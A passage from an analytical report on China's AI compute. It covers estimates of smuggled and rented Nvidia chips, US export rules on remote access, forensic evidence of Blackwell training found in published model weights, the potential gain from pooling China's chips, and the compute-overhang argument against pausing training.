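At the Super Micro case's ratio of dollars to chips, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, or 27 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for the two years. If the Chinese records reflect black-market prices, which can be one and a half to two times the maker's price, the number falls to between 90,000 and 120,000. The gap may also have innocent causes, since countries often classify or value the same goods differently and not every server contains a restricted chip. The data are consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but don't prove it, and they cover only one route.

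In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Tom's Hardware converted this to about 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s. That is between 2.1 and 3.8 million H100 equivalents, well above the top of Epoch AI's interval.

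The conversion assumes that SemiAnalysis counted only the power of the chips. If it counted the power of whole data centres, each gigawatt would represent fewer chips. Grunewald puts the Super Micro servers at just over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would equal about fifteen such schemes, or around 2 million H100e.

SemiAnalysis's figure differs from Epoch AI's partly because it includes most of 2026. But to get from 660,000 at the end of 2025 to 2 million by November, smugglers would have had to move chips at about three times the 2025 rate. Legal imports are too small to explain the rest of the difference. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale, and these would draw less than 2 percent of 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis claims that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. Outsiders cannot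 check SemiAnalysis's figure because the firm has not disclosed the number of chips, their generations or how it converted them into power.

| Source | Period | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
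| Juniewicz, Malaysian route only | 2024–25 | 90,000–180,000 (converted from dollars) | none given |
| SemiAnalysis, via Tom's Hardware | to November 2026 | about 2 million or more (converted from power) | none given |

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has long responded to such estimates by saying there is no evidence of diversion. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said so in May 2025. Prosecutors allege that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Super Micro servers were on their way to China that same month.

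This no longer holds as a general statement. Sun has pleaded guilty. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that the Texas company Hao Global and its founder have also pleaded guilty, admitting that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had legally shipped a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

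Nvidia would have a better case if it argued that diversion happens but is small. The volumes backed by specific evidence are small. The $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment comes to about 29,000 H100e, and Epoch AI counts another 1,776 from Hao Global, the number believed to have reached China under the plea deal. Together that is less than 2 percent of the chips in China, and any higher estimate relies on inference. But if the total were that low, a buyer with $2.5 billion worth of servers would have diverted them for only a few weeks, and the rest would have to be somewhere inspectors have not found.

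The size of the problem also depends on the comparison. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e is a third of China's stock but about 3 percent of the world's, which a company selling worldwide might reasonably call minor.

Nvidia also argues that diverted servers are of limited use because they get no official support or software updates, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. ChinaTalk takes this argument seriously because it is unclear how well smuggled chips work in very large clusters, where breakdowns are frequent, or how easily engineers from outside Nvidia can repair them. These problems could make the chips less useful for big training runs, but they matter less for inference, which needs fewer chips working together. Buyers who pay up to twice the normal price presumably expect to use the chips, so most are probably already in use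 rather than held in reserve.

Nvidia may be right about Megaspeed. If all 50,000 missing chips are in Southeast Asia, Epoch AI's list of known cases would shrink by about 40 percent. Epoch's overall estimate would fall by less, because it already allowed for that possibility. Nvidia could strengthen its claim considerably by publishing how many chips it found and where. Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack to its first buyer from serial numbers alone.

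## Chips rented abroad and the hardware traces left in published models

A Chinese company can use advanced Nvidia chips without smuggling them by renting them in Malaysia or Japan and sending them work over a network. These chips are left out of China's total whether chips are counted by country or by owner, because they are listed under the country where they are located or the company that bought them, often an American cloud company.

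### Why the export rules left renting alone

American export controls developed around items that cross a border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a company selling computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In October 2023, BIS barred sellers from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether this covered chips that only ran a Chinese customer's work. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips.

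BIS took a fairly relaxed view of training models abroad for Chinese companies in May 2025, when it announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), it told chip suppliers to treat such training as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, but did not ban it.

Chinese companies made heavy use of the gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, and some probably do, but American authorities can collect intelligence more easily there. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e). According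 to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have also reserved much of the capacity now under construction in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand for five to seven years.

Smaller companies have improvised ways to use chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 4.8 petabytes of training data, which the engineers loaded onto 300 rented Nvidia servers. They flew because sending that much data over the internet would have been slow or conspicuous.

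Renting chips can also come close to owning them. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents chips to it, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

### How much Chinese companies rent

No public record shows how much foreign computing power Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

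King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits on the US compute that Chinese companies rent. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million, and removing the capacity that American frontier laboratories use left about 11 million. She finally put the rentable stock at about 9 million, a limit Chinese companies would reach only by renting every chip on the market. Her lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, provided the reports are accurate.

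ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate that Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100e abroad. Its analyst listed the known clusters, gave each a range of possible sizes, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest source of variation was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, southern Malaysia. The analyst called this part of the count "the mother of all uncertainties", and it is also the largest part.

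| Source of China's compute, as ChinaTalk estimates it | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

In November 2026 Grunewald judged that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". Published estimates support him. ChinaTalk's figures give 52 percent. Replacing ChinaTalk's rental figure with King's lower limit gives 45 percent, and using Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling gives 55 percent. The estimates agree partly because King and ChinaTalk both draw on press reports about the same few deals.

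A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its existing models. He reached about 2.8 million H100e, the same as the first count. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished, but he allows that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Even if the total is right, it does not confirm the split between sources, because fewer rented chips and more smuggled ones would produce the same sum.

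On ChinaTalk's figures, renting chips abroad raises China's compute from 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100e, a factor of about 1.6. With *g* at 15, that shortens the American lead by about two months. This reduction applies only to a lead calculated from chips inside China. The Institute for Progress's 16-fold American advantage, which implies a lead of 12 or 13 months, already includes the compute that Chinese laboratories rent.

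The ChinaTalk analyst doubted that Chinese companies could use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because signals take time to travel long distances. This seems mistaken. The chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters once the training data has arrived. A reader made much the same objection in a comment on the article, and suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Alibaba and ByteDance have also reportedly used Southeast Asian data centres for training, which is evidence against the analyst's view.

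### A supply that Washington can interrupt

A company that owns chips in China keeps them even if US policy changes. Rented chips are abroad, controlled by a supplier that needs American hardware and may have to stop serving Chinese customers. But a company can add rented capacity as fast as it can sign a contract, without having to get chips through customs.

Pressure to close the gap had been growing before November 2026. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that it made no sense to deny Chinese companies chips at home and then let them do whatever they liked in Malaysia (Fernholz, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*). In early November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies (Tom's Hardware, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese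 firms' remote access*).

The BIS rule of 16 November goes much further. Without a licence, a data centre may provide a Chinese company with at most 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of arithmetic speed. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is also equivalent to about 300 B200s, so Tencent's Japanese contract is about 50 times the limit. The rule counts linked data centres as one. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers a foreign customer that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, so hiring an intermediary does not avoid it.

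Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November, the period ends in mid-February 2027. Until then, a Chinese laboratory that expects to lose its rented chips has a reason to start its next large training run early.

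The rule has several weak points:

- A Chinese company can rent just under 750 H100e at each of many unlinked sites. That would not support a frontier training run, but it would be quite usable for inference.
- The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users of a shopping site or social network see. The chips that run them can also train language models, and an inspector may find it hard to tell which job they are doing.
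- BIS's legal authority is in doubt. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this power. The House passed the bill, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, but the Senate had still to vote.

BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals. The claim surprised the industry, and it may make data centres less willing to say who their past customers were.

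If the rule worked completely, it would remove the two months of progress that the formula attributes to renting. The real loss could be larger, because rented chips are not spread evenly across uses. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the main and most expensive stage of training. A laboratory that lost its Nvidia rentals could therefore keep serving customers but have trouble building its next model.

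Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, has gone further than most towards using domestic hardware. One of its job advertisements describes its image-generation model, GLM-Image, as trained entirely on Chinese chips. Its large language models may not have been, since the newest one that outsiders have tested still carries traces of Nvidia hardware.

### Reading the hardware from the weights

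Developers rarely reveal which chips they trained their models on. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's website, found Huawei chips mentioned in the training documents of only one notable laboratory, Zhipu. Until late 2026, the evidence that Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips came from officials and journalists. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek had several thousand of them.

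Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit group Unemployment Labs, found physical evidence in the models themselves. His report, in the version of 12 November 2026, relies on a side effect of how training begins. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives the fullest account of it:

1. Before training, software fills the model's weights with random-looking numbers. A starting number called the seed determines the whole sequence, so the same seed with the same settings always gives the same numbers.
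2. The GPU divides this work among many parallel threads. How many depends on its number of processing units. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.
3. Each thread writes its numbers at regular intervals. With 48 threads, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. The arrangement therefore differs from one type of chip to another, even when the seed is the same.
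4. Training changes most of the weights, but some survive. The model may have a row of weights for a symbol that never appeared in its training data, and that row can keep its original values exactly.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for one that reproduced the surviving values, then checked the best match on weights he had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, some combination is bound to fit fairly well by luck, and he calculated that the best such fit would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The best fits for the six Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

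He also ran the test on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right about all of them. In the most direct check, which used real chips, unmodified software on a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, 16 of the other rows matched closely and training had partly altered the last eight. An H100 could not reproduce the selected rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed.

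| Developer | Model | Matching Blackwell chips | Test on a physical Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows exact |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | no |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | all 13 rows matched |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | no |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | no |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 | no |

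The only other chip DePue found that produces the same layout is AMD's MI300X with about half of its 304 processing units switched off. He ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from small differences in the numbers themselves, and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The United States restricts the MI300X too.

### How far the evidence reaches

The report says the match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026). A developer could create the starting values on one machine and train on another, though it would have little reason to. The weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them, how the laboratory got access, or whether anyone broke the law, since rented servers in Malaysia and smuggled servers in Shanghai would leave identical numbers.

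Some press coverage added chip counts. The ixbt.com article gives about 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for the five largest runs together. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026) prices the larger clusters at $200 million to $300 million each. DePue's team derived such numbers from each model's size and a guess at its training data and duration, and says it is not confident in them. Even if they are right, they do little to settle the dispute over totals. Twelve thousand Blackwells are about 30,000 H100e, which is roughly 1 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for China and less than Tencent's contract in Japan alone covers.

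Outside checks have been limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results independently, but he has not named them. His code is public, but Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, cites a 14 November analysis that found the files cover five sets of weights and leave out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. By then no outside group had repeated the full set of tests on physical chips. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the strongest, and anyone with a B300 and the published weights should be able to confirm or refute it.

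If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, some of the model's improvement over DeepSeek-V3 came from better hardware. V4's performance already includes that gain, so it is no reason to expect the next model sooner.

The test can also miss Blackwells. It works only on published weights, so it cannot cover models that a company keeps private. Soha reports that the newest models DePue checked from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Zhipu all match Hopper chips, yet Tencent had a contract for 15,000 B200s. Tencent may use them for other models or for inference. It may also have continued training from older weights, which would keep their Hopper pattern. Most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, dates from the Hopper era, and only a small part matches a B200 or B300.

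## Stockpiled, idle and scattered chips that could be pooled

A chip counted in every estimate of a country's compute can still be part of an overhang if its owner uses it for something other than the country's best AI project. China has four such reserves: chips that companies bought before export controls took effect, under-used data centres, Huawei chips that still need memory, and chips that many firms hold separately or use to serve customers. Pooling would make them available to one laboratory.

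### Chips bought before the controls

The United States often signals its export controls in advance, and Chinese buyers stock up before they take effect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. The United States announced limits on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China.

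Companies did the same with finished chips. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought Nvidia A100s while they were legal. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's later success to the large number of chips it bought just before the controls began, and not to a talent for managing with very few. High-Flyer's purchases still matter little to the national total. An A100 counts as just under a third of an H100, so even a tenth of all the A100s in China would come to only 6,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates the country's purchases as follows:

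| Chip | On sale to China until | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

The four add up to about 440,000 H100e. Most are probably already in use, because Chinese laboratories have been short of good chips for years, and the models they have released reflect that use. The A100s are also at least four years old, and ChinaTalk does not account for chips that have burnt out.

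A company could still gain some training capacity by moving its customers from H800s to Huawei chips and H20s, which are best suited to inference. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese companies to divide the work roughly this way.

### Under-used data centres

By mid-2025 China seemed to have far more computing capacity than it needed. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports more than 500 announced projects, at least 150 of them finished by the end of 2024, citing state-affiliated sources. It also cites *MIT Technology Review*, which wrote that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was idle, according to local publications. TechRadar's *Like with EV, China could flood its market* puts utilisation at 20 to 30 percent for many centres. The government planned to link the centres with help from the three state telecoms companies and sell their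 surplus capacity through a national cloud service, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025).

These percentages are weak evidence about AI chips. According to TechRadar, part of the surplus is ordinary processor capacity, which is of little use for training large models. The vacant space in a data centre may also contain no chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) explains that Chinese developers designed many data centres for small customers, which left high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. According to a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that customers were filling new centres more slowly than expected, partly because chips were scarce.

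Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports an official figure of 1.59 million petaflops for China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second, about what an H100 performs in 16-bit arithmetic. If the official count uses that arithmetic, the total is about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. The state's trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule work on only 110,000 petaflops, or 7 percent of the total. On the same assumption, that is about 110,000 H100e, and some of those chips were surely already in use.

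The network has grown since. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) puts national capacity at 2.185 million petaflops in June 2026, with more than 70 data links between computing hubs and key regions. The state platform now lists over 2,000 computing products that developers can use on demand. The network looks more like a marketplace for small jobs than a single large machine.

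Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that the manager of a Shanghai network company told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". He gave three reasons: training needs large clusters while much of the demand is for small ones, chips sit idle outside peak hours, and the places with cheap power lack customers. Only the chips idle outside peak hours are a reserve that a laboratory could use immediately.

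### Huawei's dies and the memory they lack

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has had more logic dies than it could pair with memory.

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies. China also collected 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. By September 2025 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was also making dies in volume, and memory had become the limit on chip production. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends that year and calculated that it could have shipped 1.175 million with enough HBM. The additional 370,000 chips would equal up to 285,000 H100e, at ChinaTalk's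 rate of about 0.77 per 910C.

Their forecast for 2026 implied a much bigger gap. Chinese-made HBM would be enough for about 300,000 910Cs, whereas SMIC's whole advanced capacity could supply dies for more than 5 million. That many 910Cs would equal 3.8 million H100e, more than all the compute ChinaTalk thinks China has. This is China's largest reserve on paper, but it consists of potential factory output, not finished chips. Using it also depends on Washington's HBM controls. Patel and colleagues note that Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM in trade talks, but not for access to TSMC or to advanced chipmaking machines.

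Huawei has since found a partial way round the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. They suit the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt.
- 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the foreign stockpile and the HBM that Huawei smuggled in during 2025.
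- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

The 910Cs account for more than a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. An analyst who projects Huawei's 2026 output forward would therefore be counting on a stockpile that Huawei can use only once. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

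Forecasts for the whole country are higher because they include other suppliers. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026) reports a projection by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that capacity will reach 2.58 million petaflops, an increase of about 1.2 million. By the same conversion as before, Huawei would supply roughly three-quarters of that. The H200 has contributed little so far. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that shipments had stalled by spring and cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei was on course for the largest share of the Chinese market.

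### Chips divided among companies and customers

The largest reserve of finished chips is those already in use at companies other than the leading laboratory. UDN, citing SemiAnalysis, puts ByteDance's data-centre capacity in China at 5.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026, Alibaba's at 3.9, Tencent's at 2.4, Baidu's at 1.1 and Huawei's at 1.0, out of a total of more than 24. These figures include ordinary servers, so they show only roughly how the AI chips are distributed. DeepSeek has much less compute. The AI Futures Project estimated that it had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced compute when China as a whole had 15 percent.

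Many of these chips run services for the public. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, according to Global Times. Diverting the chips would slow or shut down popular services and reduce companies' revenue. A government might accept that in a crisis, but it would be hard to divert the chips quietly.

### What pooling would take

Some work can be done on scattered chips without moving them. A laboratory can test hundreds of ideas in separate small experiments. It can also spread much of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and trains on the better ones, across several sites. Patel and colleagues note that most of this computation is inference, which means running the model to generate the attempts. Each site could run its own copies of the model and send back the results, so pooled chips could help within weeks of an order to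 pool them.

A single large pre-training run is much harder to arrange, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Each of the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's current racks can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Between racks, the rate is 100 gigabytes a second, according to Epoch AI. Links between cities add further delay, which is a main obstacle to the national cloud according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. Huawei has put some of its 910C chips into larger groups called "super-nodes" and has deployed more than 1,000 of them, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each holds the full 384 chips, they amount to about 300,000 H100e, but a frontier run would still have to send data over the slower links between them.

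Mixing suppliers causes more trouble. Engineers program Nvidia chips with CUDA and Huawei chips with CANN, a less mature software system. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Large runs also need reliable chips, since one failed chip can interrupt thousands of others.

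If the chips had to move to one site, someone would have to build a data centre for them. Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months. The Super Micro servers, worth 141,000 H100e, would need a little over 100 megawatts, so 800,000 H100e of similar Nvidia chips would need about 600 megawatts. UDN reports that Goldman Sachs estimates Chinese chips deliver 10 to 30 percent as much computing power per watt as imported ones. Supplying 800,000 H100e with Ascends might therefore take 2 to 6 gigawatts, and the upper figure exceeds ByteDance's entire capacity in China.

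The government would also need authority over the chips' owners. State telecoms companies own about a third of China's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, but owning a data centre does not give them control of their tenants' chips. Patel and colleagues attribute weak Chinese interest in the H20 in 2025 largely to government pressure on technology firms. That is some evidence that Beijing can influence what companies buy, though asking them to give up chips they use every day would be a much larger demand. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would begin to concentrate its compute in 2026 and nearly finish by 2027, and considered this fast.

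No country has pooled its AI chips on this scale, so the times below are rough inferences from these constraints.

| Reserve | Rough size (H100e) | Possible within weeks | Slower steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought before controls | 440,000 | Swapping H20s for H800s within a company | Months to assemble larger clusters |
| Chips the state platform can schedule | 110,000 | Experiments and inference in off-peak hours | About a year to rehouse them for a large training run |
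| Huawei dies without memory | Up to 285,000 from 2025 | Nothing | Months if foreign HBM arrives, years if China must make it |
| Chips held by other firms in China | About 1.6 million | Experiments and reinforcement learning | A year or more for one very large site |

The rows overlap, because most of the older Nvidia chips and the chips on the state platform belong to firms in the last row.

### The gain in months

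If a country has 2 million H100e and its largest project uses 10 percent of them, a government that raised that share to 40 percent would expand the project from 200,000 to 800,000 H100e. Under the lag formula, this fourfold increase is worth ln(4) / ln(15) = 0.51 years, or about 6 months, which would cut a 12-month lag to 6 months. If the leader's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year rather than 15-fold, the gain is about 8 months.

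Those figures hold only if the added chips work as well as the original ones. If slow links and unfamiliar software halve their output, the project effectively has 500,000 H100e and gains about 4 months. It gets a better model only after the chips are ready and the training run has finished. The gain is available only once, since no project can use more than 100 percent of a country's chips.

The leader can also pool its chips, and it has more of them. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 were about an eighth of the American stock, so the United States could also make its largest project several times bigger. If both countries pooled everything, the ratio between their largest projects would fall from 16 to the national ratio of about 7, and the American lead would shrink from 12 months to just under 9. China would gain only about 3 months. A follower gains the full 6 months only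 if the leader does not pool.

Even without a government order, the leading American company may add compute faster than the rest. The AI Futures Project expected the company's share of the world's compute to rise from 10–15 percent to 15–20 percent by 2026 or 2027, which would regain one to two months of its lead.

### Reasons to doubt a sudden leap

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI doubted that any of this would put China in front. They found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models on Western hardware. They put SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. They also described CANN as unstable and badly documented, and noted that dozens of developers were sharing a limited supply of chips.

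Manufacturing and software limit China's total compute, and a government cannot remove those limits by decree. Pooling would, however, end the division of chips among developers. That division explains why Chinese projects are small today, but it also means the country has room to enlarge one of them.

Production estimates have risen since then. Blablová and Rahman cited a target of 400,000 Ascends for 2025, while Epoch AI later estimated actual output at 800,000. Their conclusion largely holds, since Epoch AI still puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Published specifications may also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers measured the 910C at 60 percent of an H100. At that rate, ChinaTalk's 650,000 chips of this type equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

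These are good reasons to think China will not overtake the United States on hardware this decade, but they do not rule out a one-time gain of 4 to 6 months from pooling. A gain of that size could matter a great deal to a government that believes it leads by only seven months.

On 17 September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman said that the company's next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). The chip should roughly match an H100 in arithmetic, with twice the performance of the 950DT. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) lists 288 gigabytes of memory for it, three times as much as in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. If memory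 remains the bottleneck, each gigabyte will yield a third less computing power in the new chip than in that version of the 950DT. At the same event, Huawei acknowledged that it could not make enough chips to meet demand in China.

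## Whether a pause in training stores up a later jump

During a pause in training, developers would stop enlarging their biggest runs, but chip factories could keep producing and researchers could keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers could put all the new capacity into one run. Capability would then rise in a single jump instead of several smaller steps, and safety researchers would have less time to study each level before the next arrived. Some people who take the risks of AI seriously oppose a pause for this reason.

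### Altman's argument and his chip plans

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought it safest for human-level AI to come soon and for takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, to be slow. He argued that an early arrival would make a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". He also wrote that leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast training compute grows.

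One reader objected that developers in 2023 could still scale up a long way within a few years, so early AI would arrive with plenty of hardware in reserve. The same reader later distinguished two ten-year cases. In one, developers work steadily and use new chips as they arrive. In the other, they stop for ten years while chips accumulate, and then build. Altman's argument is much stronger against stopping than against steady but slower work.

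Altman later tried to raise money for new chip factories, a plan that LessWrong commenters put at $7 trillion. In 2025 OpenAI secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion, according to a note added to the discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. Critics there argued that anyone who fears a stockpile of chips should not add to it. A commenter who works on AI chips replied that idle chips are the danger, and that developers learn from each step if every new chip goes straight into use. In the commenter's view, the dangerous case would be a world that ignored AI for 20 years while computing became 256 times cheaper.

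That reply holds only as long as nobody pauses. The more chips the world makes each year, the more computing capacity would build up during a later pause. In arguing for haste, Altman also assumes that chip production will grow anyway, which is harder to accept from someone who is trying to speed up that growth.

### Precedents in other technologies

If pauses store up jumps, other technologies should show some examples. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs, drawn from 135 entries in a database of costs and production volumes and 21 case studies that AI Impacts had collected for its research on sudden technological progress. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether an outside event such as a war or a ban had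 caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments or scientists had banned and later allowed.

| Technology | What interrupted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | The Second World War | Little progress until 1963, then two years of rapid gains |
| Optical cable | The next generation needed three design changes at once | Rapid growth back to the old trend |
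| Particle accelerators | Existing designs reached their limits | New designs brought new growth |
| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920–1933 | No comparable cost data, but people drank less than before |
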